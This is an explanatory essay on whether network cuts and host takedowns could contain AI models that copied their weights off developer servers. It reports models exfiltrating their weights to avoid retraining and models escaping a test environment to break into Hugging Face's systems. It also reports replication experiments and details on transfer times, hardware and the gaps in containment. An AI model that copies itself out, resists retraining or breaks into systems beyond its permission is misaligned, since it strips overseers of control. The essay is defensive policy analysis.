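# Could network shutdowns contain an AI model that has copied itself off its servers?

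## How a copied model depends on networks, and what a shutdown cuts

An AI model self-exfiltrates when it copies its own files to a machine that its developer does not control. For example, a model at a company in one country might copy itself to a rented server in another. If the company finds out and switches off its own machines, the copy will keep running because it does not need anything on them.

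The company can no longer stop the model just by shutting down its own servers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from advanced AI, says more generally that shutting down servers stops working as a safeguard once a model can replicate reliably. There may also be more than one copy. In a hypothetical scenario in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control, several outside copies are already running when researchers try to isolate the original. Most of the remaining options involve networks. Someone can ask the hosting company to unplug the server, and at the extreme, a group of governments could try to switch off the internet. How well these options would work depends on what a copy uses a network for.

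### What a copy is and what it needs

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusted until the model performed well. They are stored as an ordinary file, and whoever has that file and suitable hardware can run the model. Who made the copy matters little for containment, and *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) treats a rogue employee and a rogue AI as two ways the same loss can happen.

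The size of a model's file is its number of weights multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. A small model with nine billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 18 gigabytes, less than some video games. A model with a trillion weights takes up a terabyte even at one byte each.

Running the model takes chips, memory and electricity, because a computer has to load the weights into memory and do a great deal of arithmetic with them for every word of output. A terabyte is more than one current data-centre chip can hold, so a very large model has to run on several chips with fast links between them. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), which reports replication experiments, counts this as a barrier for a rogue frontier model, because the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure and far more hardware. Small models can run on many more kinds of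 hardware. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study from the AI developer Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) found that a nine-billion-weight model could get a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. They have in mind household devices such as television boxes, which no one could shut off from a central point.

A copy of the model is running when it is computing and dormant when it is only stored on a disk. A dormant copy sends no traffic and needs no power, and it starts running when a person or a program loads it.

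Computing does not require the internet. The network linking chips in a data centre lies inside the building, so a cut outside does not affect it. A copy split across distant machines over the internet, however, would fail when the connection did. In the experiments reported in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), the system transferred the full weights of a locally stored model, so the copy could keep running on a local network with no outside connection. By contrast, some agent programs send each question to a model on their developer's servers. Copies of such a program can spread widely, but they all stop working when the developer stops serving their requests.

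### Four uses of a network

A copy cut off from the network can no longer interact with anything else. These interactions fall into four kinds, and a given cut may stop one kind while leaving another nearly intact.

**Copying to new machines** is the use of the network that needs the most capacity. A terabyte of weights crosses a ten-gigabit data-centre link in about 13 minutes, but takes more than nine days over a ten-megabit link, which is about the upload speed a home satellite connection might offer. A shutdown that leaves a few slow links open can therefore still greatly slow the spread of a large model. It is less effective against a small one, since 18 gigabytes would cross the same ten-megabit link in four hours.

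**Coordinating copies.** Copies can coordinate over almost any surviving connection, since a page of instructions is only a few kilobytes. Coordination can matter a good deal. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes separate agents that pooled discoveries and divided up work over an unauthorised shared channel. In OpenAI's judgment, this took them well beyond what any one of them might have managed alone.

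A copied model needs a network path to its target to send messages, break into other systems or operate remote equipment. An internet shutdown cuts off distant targets but not systems on the copy's local network, so a copy inside a factory or hospital could still do harm there.

**Obtaining money or computing.** A copy on a rented server, unlike one on a hijacked machine, needs someone to pay the rent. To grow, a copy needs more servers. A shutdown immediately stops new income and new rentals, but a server already paid for keeps running until the rental period ends.

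### How traffic gets from one machine to another

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks, called autonomous systems, that pass traffic to one another. Each follows the routing policy of one operator, such as an internet provider, a cloud company or a university.

Suppose the copy on the rented server sends its weights to a machine in a third country. The server first needs that machine's numerical address. If it has only a name, such as example.org, it gets the address by querying the Domain Name System (DNS), a directory spread over many servers. If it already has the address, it skips this step. It then cuts the file into small packets, puts the destination address on each, and passes them to the hosting company's router. The router looks up the address in a table and forwards each packet to a neighbouring autonomous system, where another router does the same, until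 the packets arrive. The receiving machine returns acknowledgements, and the server resends any missing packets.

The routing tables come from the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), through which each autonomous system announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach. The neighbours pass the announcement on, and every router chooses among the available paths. A route withdrawal announces that a network no longer offers a path to those addresses. Routers with another path switch to it, and those without one drop the packets. If no path remains, the machines still have power and working cables, but the rest of the internet has no route to them. Outgoing packets may still leave, but an ordinary file transfer fails because the acknowledgements cannot get back. Two machines inside the same autonomous system can often keep exchanging traffic, since they don't rely on the routes it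 announces to outsiders.

Losing DNS would do less damage. People who type names into browsers would be unable to reach most of the internet, but software with a list of numerical addresses could still connect. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study from the American research institute RAND, Vermeer (2025) calls DNS "a solution to a human problem" and doubts that losing it would hinder a capable AI much.

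Both systems depend on physical infrastructure. Many networks connect at internet exchange points to hand traffic to one another, and submarine cables reportedly carry over 99 percent of traffic between continents. Vermeer cites counts of more than 1,000 exchange points with at least two connected networks and more than 600 active or planned cables. Disabling exchange points or cables would not stop all traffic, because large companies also link their networks directly and satellites provide a lower-capacity route that needs no cable. When one cable fails, BGP moves traffic to the remaining routes.

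### Five levels of intervention

A responder can step in at five levels, from a single machine to the whole internet. At the narrowest level, the hosting company or data centre disconnects the server or turns it off. If copies sit on many machines with many owners, the closest precedent is the takedown of a botnet, a set of infected machines that an attacker controls. Defenders seize the servers that send the machines commands, or redirect the machines to a sinkhole, a server that the defenders run to count the machines and cut them off from the attacker. The three broader measures are withdrawing routes to whole networks, isolating a country, and shutting down the internet globally.

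| Level | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts | All four network uses for that copy; its computing too, if the host cuts the power | Copies elsewhere; the stored file, until someone erases it |
| Scattered machines | Coordination through the seized servers, and any copying or fundraising that relied on them | Computing on every machine the takedown did not clean; direct contact between machines |
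| Routes | All four uses across the edge of the affected networks | Computing; traffic inside each network |
| A country | All four uses across the border; domestic ones only if providers shut domestic service as well | Computing; copies abroad; satellite links |
| The globe | In principle, all four uses between networks everywhere | Computing; local networks; any private links that stay up |

The right-hand column includes computing at every level except the first. Stopping a running copy requires cutting the machine's power or erasing its disk, and a dormant copy has to be erased or destroyed. A wider network shutdown places more copies under the same restriction, including copies that nobody has found, but it does not end them, and it disrupts everyone else much more.

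### Containment and eradication

A network cut can at most achieve containment, which means stopping copies from spreading, communicating or acting, even if they still exist. It can't achieve eradication, which means removing every copy, running or dormant. Vermeer reaches the same conclusion about a global shutdown through BGP, and adds that people would then have to organise the eradication without the internet.

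Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, bases a response plan on the distinction between containing a system and neutralising it. Containment comes first. It stops the system from operating freely but may not destroy it. Responders must then neutralise the threat before they lift the restrictions, because lifting them early restores the original conditions. He warns that an adversarial system might leave dormant clones on many devices and restart from those. He also lists five kinds of infrastructure that such a system depends on: networks, data centres, power, production and robots. He argues that a system needs all five to function at global scale but can survive in one place with only some of them. If that is right, cutting networks can reduce a worldwide problem to a number of local ones, which responders then have to find and deal with one at a time.

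Finding every copy is the hard part. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that authorities might be able to stop weights from spreading beyond a limited group, but that verifying no one had made another copy would be extremely difficult. A file doesn't record how many times it has been copied. To confirm eradication, responders would therefore have to prove that no other copy exists, whereas they can at least partly check containment by watching whether traffic has stopped.

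### Reaction time, coverage and the available evidence

How well a measure contains a model depends on its reaction time and its coverage. Reaction time runs from the first outside copy to the moment the measure takes effect. It includes the days or weeks before anyone notices the copy and the hours officials spend debating what to do, so it may be a month even if a router can process a route withdrawal in seconds. Coverage is the share of copies, machines or network paths that the measure reaches. Coverage of 99 percent may slow the spread almost as well as full coverage, but it does not eradicate the model, because one surviving copy with a working connection can start spreading again.

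A shutdown's coverage is also hard to measure. Outside observers can count the networks that went offline but not the copies of the model, so even if a shutdown cuts nearly all of a country's connections, they can't tell what share of the copies that matter it has cut off.

Nobody has publicly reported a network cut against a model that had copied its weights to outside machines. The closest case is the July 2026 incident, which observers cited in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describe as the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long feared. It differed in that the models were running on OpenAI's own systems while they acted on other people's. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the company stopped the evaluations, at first denied all outbound network access to the research workloads involved, and later locked down the weights.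 It could take these steps because it still controlled the weights.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise that simulated a harder case. Participants acted as senior American security officials and had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Such exercises can show what officials would consider ordering, but not how quickly a real network would go down or how much of it would stay up.

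The best evidence on what a shutdown cuts comes from events that had nothing to do with AI. Governments have cut their own countries off the internet, which provides figures for how fast an order takes effect and how much traffic still gets through. But those shutdowns targeted people with telephones, who are easier to stop than software that can try every remaining path. Routing failures show how quickly withdrawn routes disappear from the wider internet, though they were mostly accidents that engineers were trying to fix, whereas a responder would have to keep the outage going. Botnet takedowns are the closest match for copies scattered across machines whose owners suspect nothing, and they involve an opponent who adapts and rebuilds. The comparison is still loose, because a file of weights is typically thousands of times larger than ordinary malware and needs far more computing power to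 run. These differences should make copies of a model slower to spread than a botnet and somewhat easier to spot.

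## How fast copies could spread, and how late they might be noticed

A network cut contains only the copies still inside the network when it takes effect, so a responder needs to know how quickly copies move. Three groups of researchers published experiments on this in 2026. In the fastest, a model set up a new copy of itself about once an hour. In the slowest case, copying onto cheap household devices, the researchers expect the number of copies to double every few days.

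### Four servers on three continents

The fastest spread is reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, which Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, published in May. The researchers rented four servers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, each with one GPU, the type of chip that runs most large AI models. They started Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion weights that anyone can download, on the first server. They gave it one written instruction, to break into the next server and set up a working copy of itself there. Each new copy received the same instruction from its predecessor and broke into the next server.

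The model completed three hops in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes a hop, with nobody intervening after the start. The last copy was still working when the researchers ended the run. Moving the file probably took up little of each hop. At one or two bytes per weight, the file is 27 to 54 gigabytes, which would take four to seven minutes to transfer at one gigabit per second. Most of the time was probably spent gaining access to the next machine, installing software and loading the model.

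That was a single successful chain. Palisade also ran many trials on a simulated network to see how often attempts succeed. It counted a trial as a success if the new copy answered requests. The table shows the results for the first hop.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
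| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The Claude and GPT models copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, a file of about 119 gigabytes, because their own weights sit on their developers' servers. Their success rates therefore show how well a strong model can do the work, which helps in guessing what downloadable models will be able to do once they catch up. Claude's rate rose from 6 percent for a model released in May 2025 to 81 percent for one released in February 2026, and newer models have come out since.

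Refusals lowered the totals considerably. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs, so it produced a working copy in only 7 percent of the 124. I doubt these refusals would help a responder much.

 The refusals were inconsistent, and anyone who holds a model's weights can train the habit out of it.

Success rates also fell along the chain. For Qwen3.5-122B, the rate was 19 percent on the first hop, 9 percent on the second and 6 percent on the third, each against different targets. But a copy that fails can try again, and one success is enough to continue the chain.

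Palisade made the targets easy. Each ran a purpose-built web application with a single flaw, had none of the defences a company would normally install, and stored a password that gave full control of the machine. Palisade also told the model which machine to attack. The 54-minute hop time therefore leaves out the search a model would have to do on the open internet, for a machine that it could reach and break into and that had a large enough GPU. Palisade considers this search the most likely bottleneck and did not test it at scale.

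### A worm on 33 machines

A group led from the University of Toronto tested a worm, meaning malware that copies itself from machine to machine without human help, on something closer to an ordinary office network. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a June paper by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, describes how the worm used a language model to work out a separate attack for each machine. The group released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices, and let it run for seven days each time.

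On average the worm identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. Going from one infected machine to about 21 in a week means doubling roughly every 38 hours. Growth was probably less steady than that, because a worm on a closed network slows down as it runs out of machines to infect.

The 38-hour figure also overstates how fast the weights spread. When the worm took over a machine with a GPU, it installed the model there. On weaker machines it installed only the surrounding program, which sent its queries to one of the GPU machines. Cutting the weaker machines off from the GPU machines would therefore leave the weaker ones infected but unable to plan an attack. The GPU machines would keep running, and as Guan and colleagues point out, the worm has no single control point that a defender could remove.

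Conventional worms can be far faster. WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017. It used the same attack everywhere, which saved time but meant that one patch could block it. The Toronto worm had no fixed method, and it even read published advisories to exploit three vulnerabilities disclosed after its model's training had ended.

The researchers had planted common vulnerabilities on every machine, so the share the worm infected is weak evidence of how far it would spread on a well-kept network. They also gave the worm no means of hiding, to limit the harm if someone misused their work. A real attacker might make a worm spread more slowly so that it stayed hidden longer.

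### Television boxes

Both of those experiments relied on GPUs. Zhou and Freeman, the Anthropic researchers mentioned earlier, wanted to know whether a model could run without them. They split a model with 26 billion weights across 15 Android television boxes (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). Each box cost about $55 and had four gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the model on its own.

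It worked, at a speed of 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that rate, a page and a half of text, about 1,000 tokens, would take 43 minutes.

Their test of spreading used eight cloud machines set up to imitate Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials, and no other downloadable model they tried completed the whole process. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), GLM-5.2 directed the work from a separate server because the imitation devices were too small to run it. It installed a much smaller model on them instead of copying itself. In a real outbreak of this kind, a responder could stop the spread by finding and disconnecting the server directing it.

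A replicator that did fit on such devices would spread slowly, and Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days. In a 2026 post, *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices*, the security company Red Code attributes to them estimates of 28 to 51 hours to prepare a device with a nine-billion-weight model and 71 to 150 hours with the 26-billion-weight one. Those figures are plausible. Writing 100,000 tokens at 0.39 tokens a second takes 71 hours, so slow generation could explain most of the delay.

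Copies that shared notes could spread faster as their numbers grew, at least until they ran short of devices. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies, their success rate at setting up a device rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones. Cutting the links between copies would stop the sharing but would not erase notes they already had.

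Zhou and Freeman also forecast that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, one with 30 billion weights or fewer should match GLM-5.2 on these tasks by the end of 2026. They call this a rough estimate, and nobody has yet published a test of it. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes their statement that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

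Palisade's 27-billion-weight model had an easier installation job than the one in the Anthropic tests, because it used standard servers with powerful chips, while the Anthropic tests involved unfamiliar and much weaker hardware. Its success therefore doesn't show that the forecast was met seven months early.

### What the critics dispute

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the Anthropic experiment was "engineered to succeed". According to Nolan, Kurtzer pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the programs had instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no login. The Dispute Index lists similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of the technology site The Register. Zhou and Freeman had already conceded the point about logins, and they describe their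 result as an upper bound on real-world success.

Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, made the same complaint about Palisade's work. He compared its test environments to "soft jelly" and thought that even a medium level of monitoring would make the outcome look much less frightening. Palisade answers in its paper that the main contribution concerns what happens after a break-in, and that other work shows models getting better at breaking in.

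Instructions to spread matter a great deal to whether a model would ever do this unprompted, but much less to how fast it would spread once it had started, and a person could supply the instruction anyway. Undefended targets do affect speed, because they remove the time a model would spend searching for targets and failing against defended ones. A real hop should therefore take longer than 54 minutes on average. Nobody has measured how much longer, and it could be hours or weeks depending on how many exposed machines there are.

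Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* also doubted that a large model could move unnoticed, because moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would create a lot of suspicious traffic. One of them, Watkins, considered it infeasible at present for anything as powerful as Mythos, one of Anthropic's largest models, to replicate itself. Palisade replies that large model transfers are routine wherever people work with AI. Both can be right, since a 119-gigabyte upload from an accountant's office should stand out, but a company that trains models may see many in a day. Such a company would also have the chips a large copy needs.

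Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, has said that the world is fast approaching a point where a rogue AI could copy itself to thousands of computers and no one could shut it down. Experiments so far have been far smaller. The longest unattended chain, in the Toronto experiment, reached seven generations of copies, and the largest network had 33 machines.

### How much protection size gives

A file's shortest possible transfer time is its size in bits divided by the bandwidth. A byte is eight bits, so a 119-gigabyte file is 952 gigabits and would take at least 952 seconds, or about 16 minutes, to transfer over a link of one gigabit per second.

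Nolan reports that some of the largest models may have more than five trillion weights. At one byte each, the weights would fill a file of about five terabytes. The table compares that file with the Palisade file and with a nine-billion-weight model stored at two bytes a weight.

| Size of file | 100 Mbit/s | 1 Gbit/s | 10 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 GB | 24 minutes | 2.4 minutes | 14 seconds |
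| 119 GB | 2 hours 39 minutes | 16 minutes | 95 seconds |
| 5 TB | 4 days 15 hours | 11 hours 7 minutes | 1 hour 7 minutes |

Real transfers take longer because they usually share the link with other traffic. If a company limited its outgoing connections to 100 megabits a second, it would have more than four days to notice an unauthorised transfer of a five-terabyte model before it finished. At data-centre speeds, it would have about an hour. With a small model, it would have hardly any time to intervene at either speed.

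Memory is a tighter limit than bandwidth. Palisade used two GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each to run the 119-gigabyte model. A five-terabyte model would fill 63 of these GPUs, with no room left for computation, and they would need fast links to one another. Splitting it across television boxes with four gigabytes each would take at least 1,250 boxes, and the model would be too slow to be useful. For now, a copy of one of the largest models has to run in a data centre, where an operator can find it and shut it down.

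That assumes the operator is watching and willing to act. *The Closing Window* argues that frontier models are small enough that a catastrophically dangerous one could very likely run on an unmonitored cluster. Sixty-three GPUs fit into a handful of racks, and plenty of companies and universities own that many. A model's size narrows the search to places with a lot of computing power, but those places may not be monitored.

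Smaller models can run on many more machines. The model that crossed three continents needs only one GPU, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour, and Palisade says high-end consumer graphics cards can run it. For the smallest models, the main limit is capability rather than hardware. Saxton put a one-billion-weight model on the small computer that controls his house lights. The file was 768 megabytes, which a 100-megabit link carries in about a minute, and the model wrote faster than he could read. But it issued a command for a garage light that was not on the list of devices he had given it. A model that makes mistakes like this is unlikely to complete a long series of installation steps.

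The models to watch lie between these extremes, at roughly nine to thirty billion weights. They are small enough to run on ordinary hardware and can already do many of the steps. As they improve, a capable model is less likely to be too large for ordinary hardware, so responders will have less reason to expect that every copy is in a data centre.

### How long a copy might go unnoticed

Speed matters more if nobody notices the first copy at once, and the record of ordinary break-ins suggests that nobody would. Palisade cites a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intruder, from the 2024 report of the security firm Mandiant. Half of the intrusions lasted longer, and the median leaves out any that nobody ever found. In 10 days, a model could make about 270 hops, one after another, at the pace of the Palisade chain. At the Toronto worm's average rate, the number of infected machines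 could double six times.

A copied model should be easier to spot than a human intruder in some respects. It adds a very large file, keeps a GPU busy and runs a new server program, and it may also scan the network for further targets. Someone whose own work needs that GPU might notice within hours that it had slowed down. But the program looks much like any other AI service, so an administrator who found it could delete it as an unauthorised experiment without realising that there were more copies elsewhere.

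Household devices have no administrator. Red Code says the long preparation times on such hardware give defenders a substantial window, and recommends that they look for large model transfers and for heavy computing that lasts for hours. The owner of a television box won't check for either. An internet provider could, and it could also set up decoy devices to catch copies as they arrive. Without such monitoring, the number of copies would grow unnoticed, even if it took several days to double.

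Even a developer may not stop its own models in time. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's models had already broken into Hugging Face's systems by the time OpenAI stopped the evaluations. If the models had sent out a copy of their weights before then, stopping the evaluations would not have affected that copy.

### Whether a model has already escaped

As of December 2026, nobody has publicly documented a model taking its weights out of its developer's control on its own initiative. All three 2026 experiments gave the model a goal that involved spreading.

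Models have tried to copy themselves off their servers in controlled tests, usually under specific pressure. Palisade cites a 2024 study by Greenblatt and colleagues in which Claude 3 Opus exfiltrated its weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials after training on documents that said it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5 percent. The British government's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, although models' success rate on its replication tasks had risen from 5 to 60 percent in two years.

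This record is reassuring about how current models tend to behave, but it can include only escapes that somebody noticed. It also leaves out the simpler route, in which a person downloads an open model and tells it to spread. In either case, the first outsider able to notice may well be the company that owns the machine running the copy.

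## Removing copies at hosting companies and data centres

A company that finds a copy on its own machine can switch it off without asking anyone. If the developer finds out first, it has to work out where the copy went and persuade the owner of that hardware to act. Switching off a server takes minutes, but the steps before that have taken from an hour to several years in comparable cases.

### From the developer's server to the host's power switch

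The developer's first job is to block outbound transfers so that no more copies leave, as OpenAI did in July 2026 when it denied outbound network access to the workloads involved. Interrupting a transfer also helps, because a model missing some of its weights will not normally run. Even after noticing a transfer, engineers may hesitate to block all outgoing traffic because this also interrupts legitimate work on the same machines.

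Next, the developer has to identify the receiving addresses. Its network logs should show which addresses received large amounts of data and when, and public registries list the company that holds each block of addresses. The exact time matters because cloud companies reassign addresses from one customer to another. An address may also belong to a machine that only passed the file on, in which case responders need a second company's logs. It is also hard to find out who is responsible for server space when several resellers rent it on to one another, according to the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security's *Brief van de minister van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2026), a letter to parliament.

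The host and the developer may each have only part of the information about an escaped copy. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous attack, and that OpenAI revealed only days later that its own models were behind it. A host that finds an unfamiliar model on a server may likewise not know whose it is.

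**Contacting the host** can work quickly if the host is willing to help. In June 2026, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, 2026) reported on 200 servers in the Netherlands that controlled at least 17 million infected devices. Police seized several of the servers for investigation, and the hosting provider took the botnet offline.

If the host ignores a request, responders have to take legal action, which is slower. Dutch police and prosecutors prefer to start with a voluntary request. If that fails, a prosecutor can in some cases order the removal, but needs an examining judge's authorisation first. The European Union's Digital Services Act then obliges the host to carry out the order without delay. If the server is abroad, responders may need help from another country's authorities. Even a host that follows the Dutch industry's code of conduct could be too slow, because the code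 asks hosts to read their abuse mailbox daily, and each hop in the Palisade chain took less than an hour.

Before wiping the machine, the host should save the contents of its memory and disk, which may show where the copy sent further copies. It can disconnect the machine from the network first, so that the copy can't spread in the meantime. Cutting the power immediately would be simpler but would lose whatever was in memory. The saved disk also contains a copy of the model's weights, so someone has to guard it.

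Suspending the customer's account prevents it from renting more machines, and the account's records may reveal other machines it already rents. This doesn't work well for a copy on a hijacked server, because the account belongs to a legitimate customer. The host has to reach that customer or take down a working business's server without its consent.

Finally, the host isolates the machine or powers it off. For a rented virtual server, an employee can do this from a control panel. If the customer owns the hardware and only rents space in the building, a technician may have to find the right rack and pull a cable. The host must also erase the disk and any backups, or a dormant copy will remain.

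### McColo

Some hosts refuse to do any of this. Their upstream networks, the larger networks they pay to carry their traffic to the rest of the internet, can still cut them off. If all of a host's upstream networks do so, its servers keep running but lose contact with the outside. The best-documented case is McColo, a hosting company in San Jose, California, whose upstream networks disconnected it in November 2008.

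*How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) reports that McColo housed the command servers of six major botnets. The anti-spam organisation Spamhaus had complained about the company for several years without result. Brian Krebs, a Washington Post reporter, then spent four months collecting evidence from security companies and took it to McColo's two upstream networks, Hurricane Electric and Global Crossing. *Spam Volume Drops When ISPs Terminate McColo* (Claburn, 2008) reported that Hurricane Electric cut McColo off within the hour. Global Crossing also withdrew its service, and McColo went offline on 11 November.

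Spam fell 60 percent in the first 24 hours by Claburn's figures, from an average of 30.1 messages a second in the previous month to 11.9. Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust* gives about the same figure for attempted deliveries, but cites other reports of anything from 5 to 90 percent. Spamhaus thought the low figures probably came from people who counted only the spam that got past their first filters, which had always stopped most botnet spam. Clayton also found uneven drops at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Emails that it rejected because the recipient didn't exist fell from as many as 900,000 a day to about 50,000, a much steeper drop than in spam overall. Anyone judging a network cut by a model's visible activity would have the same difficulty, because the result would depend on which traffic they counted.

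On Saturday 15 November, McColo came back online through a reseller that connected it to the San Jose site of Telia, a European network. Telia cancelled the connection after a few hours according to Spamhaus, or after about 12 hours according to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *McColo Briefly Returns, Hands Off Botnet Control*. While McColo was connected, the security company Trend Micro saw it send up to 15 megabytes of data a second to servers in Russia. eWeek's *McColo Shutdown Strands Tons of Zombies* reports that FireEye, another security company, concluded that thousands of machines in the Rustock botnet had probably switched to a new command server in Russia.

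After a hosting company is cut off from the internet, a single network whose operators don't know about the cutoff can reconnect it. At 15 megabytes a second, the 119-gigabyte model from the Palisade trials would then take a little over two hours to reach Russia. Responders would have to warn every network that might sell the host a connection, then enter the building and switch off the machines.

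The fall in spam didn't last. Rustock and another botnet, Srizbi, were active again by the end of November. Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels bounce back* (2008) gives estimates of December's spam ranging from less than half to about two-thirds of its old level. Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) reports that spam had fully recovered by the second half of March 2009, about four months after the cut.

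Disconnecting other providers reduced spam for less time than disconnecting McColo had. Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) describes two cases from 2009. Spam recovered in less than a month after a provider called 3FN was disconnected, and in two days after another, Real Host, was disconnected. Google had already seen signs in early 2009 that spammers were changing their methods to avoid another McColo. Disconnecting McColo worked as well as it did because six botnets had put their command servers there, and a copied model that can plan for itself would have less reason to depend on a single company.

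### Seizures and sanctions in Europe

Police can go further than an upstream network by seizing the machines. On 12 November 2025, Dutch police seized about 250 physical servers from a hosting company that TechRadar's *Bulletproof hosting service shut down in massive police sting* identifies as CrazyRDP. "Bulletproof" hosts advertise that they ignore complaints and police requests. Each physical server can run many virtual ones, so the seizure took thousands of virtual servers offline. It came only after the company had turned up in more than 80 cybercrime investigations since 2022.

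The seized machines stayed off, but Spamhaus expected their criminal customers to move to other hosts rather than decline in number, and named several that could take them in. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerges* (2026) describes a more fragmented market in which new companies have replaced the dominant old ones. That gives responders more companies to deal with.

Sanctions can cut a host off from suppliers and customers, but they are easier for the host to anticipate. Stark Industries Solutions, a British-registered hosting company, appeared two weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and became a frequent base for pro-Russian cyberattacks. The EU sanctioned it in May 2025. The table combines the timeline in Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* (2025) with observations from two other security companies, GreyNoise (*Stark Industries Shell Game*)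 and ELLIO (*Sanctioned, Seized, Still Scanning*).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Stark began moving its Russian address blocks to a new Moscow company |
| 8 May 2025 | Journalists reported the coming sanctions from a leaked EU document |
| 16 May 2025 | Stark's main network had a new registered holder, its Moldovan parent company |
| 20 May 2025 | The EU sanctioned Stark and its two owners |
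| 29 May 2025 | The parent company announced a new brand, THE.Hosting, under the Dutch company WorkTitans |
| 24 June 2025 | THE.Hosting obtained its own autonomous system |
| August to November 2025 | Malicious traffic shifted from the old network to the new one |
| 18 May 2026 | Dutch investigators seized more than 800 servers and arrested two people |
| 26 May 2026 | THE.Hosting's network still announced 484 address blocks |

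Recorded Future judged the sanctions largely ineffective, because Stark's services continued under other names without significant disruption. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the site Krebs now runs, points out that the sanctions also did not cover MIRhosting, a Dutch company that provided one of Stark's two main connections to the internet. McColo, by contrast, lost both of its connections on the same day. MIRhosting's founder was one of the two people arrested a year later, and he denies supporting cybercrime or evading sanctions.

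Attacks from THE.Hosting's network continued after 800 servers were seized. ELLIO, which runs decoy machines that record who tries to break into them, counted about 20 attacking addresses from the network on the day of the raid, 28 the next day and 32 the day after. By 26 May, about a third of the address ranges ELLIO had seen in use over the previous 90 days were unreachable. The rest were still reachable, so at least one upstream network must have been carrying their traffic.

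KrebsOnSecurity reproduces a message telling customers on the machines seized in the raid that their data was lost and could not be recovered. A model whose only copy was on one of those servers would also have been lost.

Removal would probably be faster in an emergency than in these cases. The Dutch minister writes that criminal investigations into such hosts can last months or years, and much of that time goes into building a case for court. Contacting an upstream network doesn't require a conviction, and Hurricane Electric acted less than an hour after seeing the evidence. An escaped model would presumably also get more attention than spam. But Stark survived for a year after the sanctions, which suggests a risk when officials announce or leak measures before they take effect.

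### What hosts know about their customers

Removing copies would be easier if every host knew who was renting its machines. A large cloud company usually has payment details, login records and a list of each customer's servers. It also measures traffic and processor use, partly for billing, but doesn't normally look at what a customer is running. Companies that rent out AI chips have much the same records, but some are marketplaces for many small owners' hardware, so responders would also have to contact the owner. At the other extreme, the host CrazyRDP sold accounts without checking identities or keeping logs.

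European rules largely leave hosting companies to decide whether to verify their customers' identities. The Digital Services Act imposes no general duty to do so. Hosts must check whether a customer is on the EU's sanctions list, but this does little to stop a customer using a new name. Some Dutch hosts verify identities voluntarily, while others deliberately stay out of the industry code that recommends it.

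The Dutch government would like to make checks compulsory for all hosts, but fears that a national rule would push the worst ones into neighbouring countries. It is seeking a European rule instead, and sees the Act's evaluation in 2027 as one opportunity to propose it. In the United States, the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers.

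In the meantime, the Dutch police send hosting companies a list of resellers that advertise themselves as bulletproof, and last did so in March 2026. The minister considers this effective because some hosts hadn't known whom they were renting to and could then end the contract at once.

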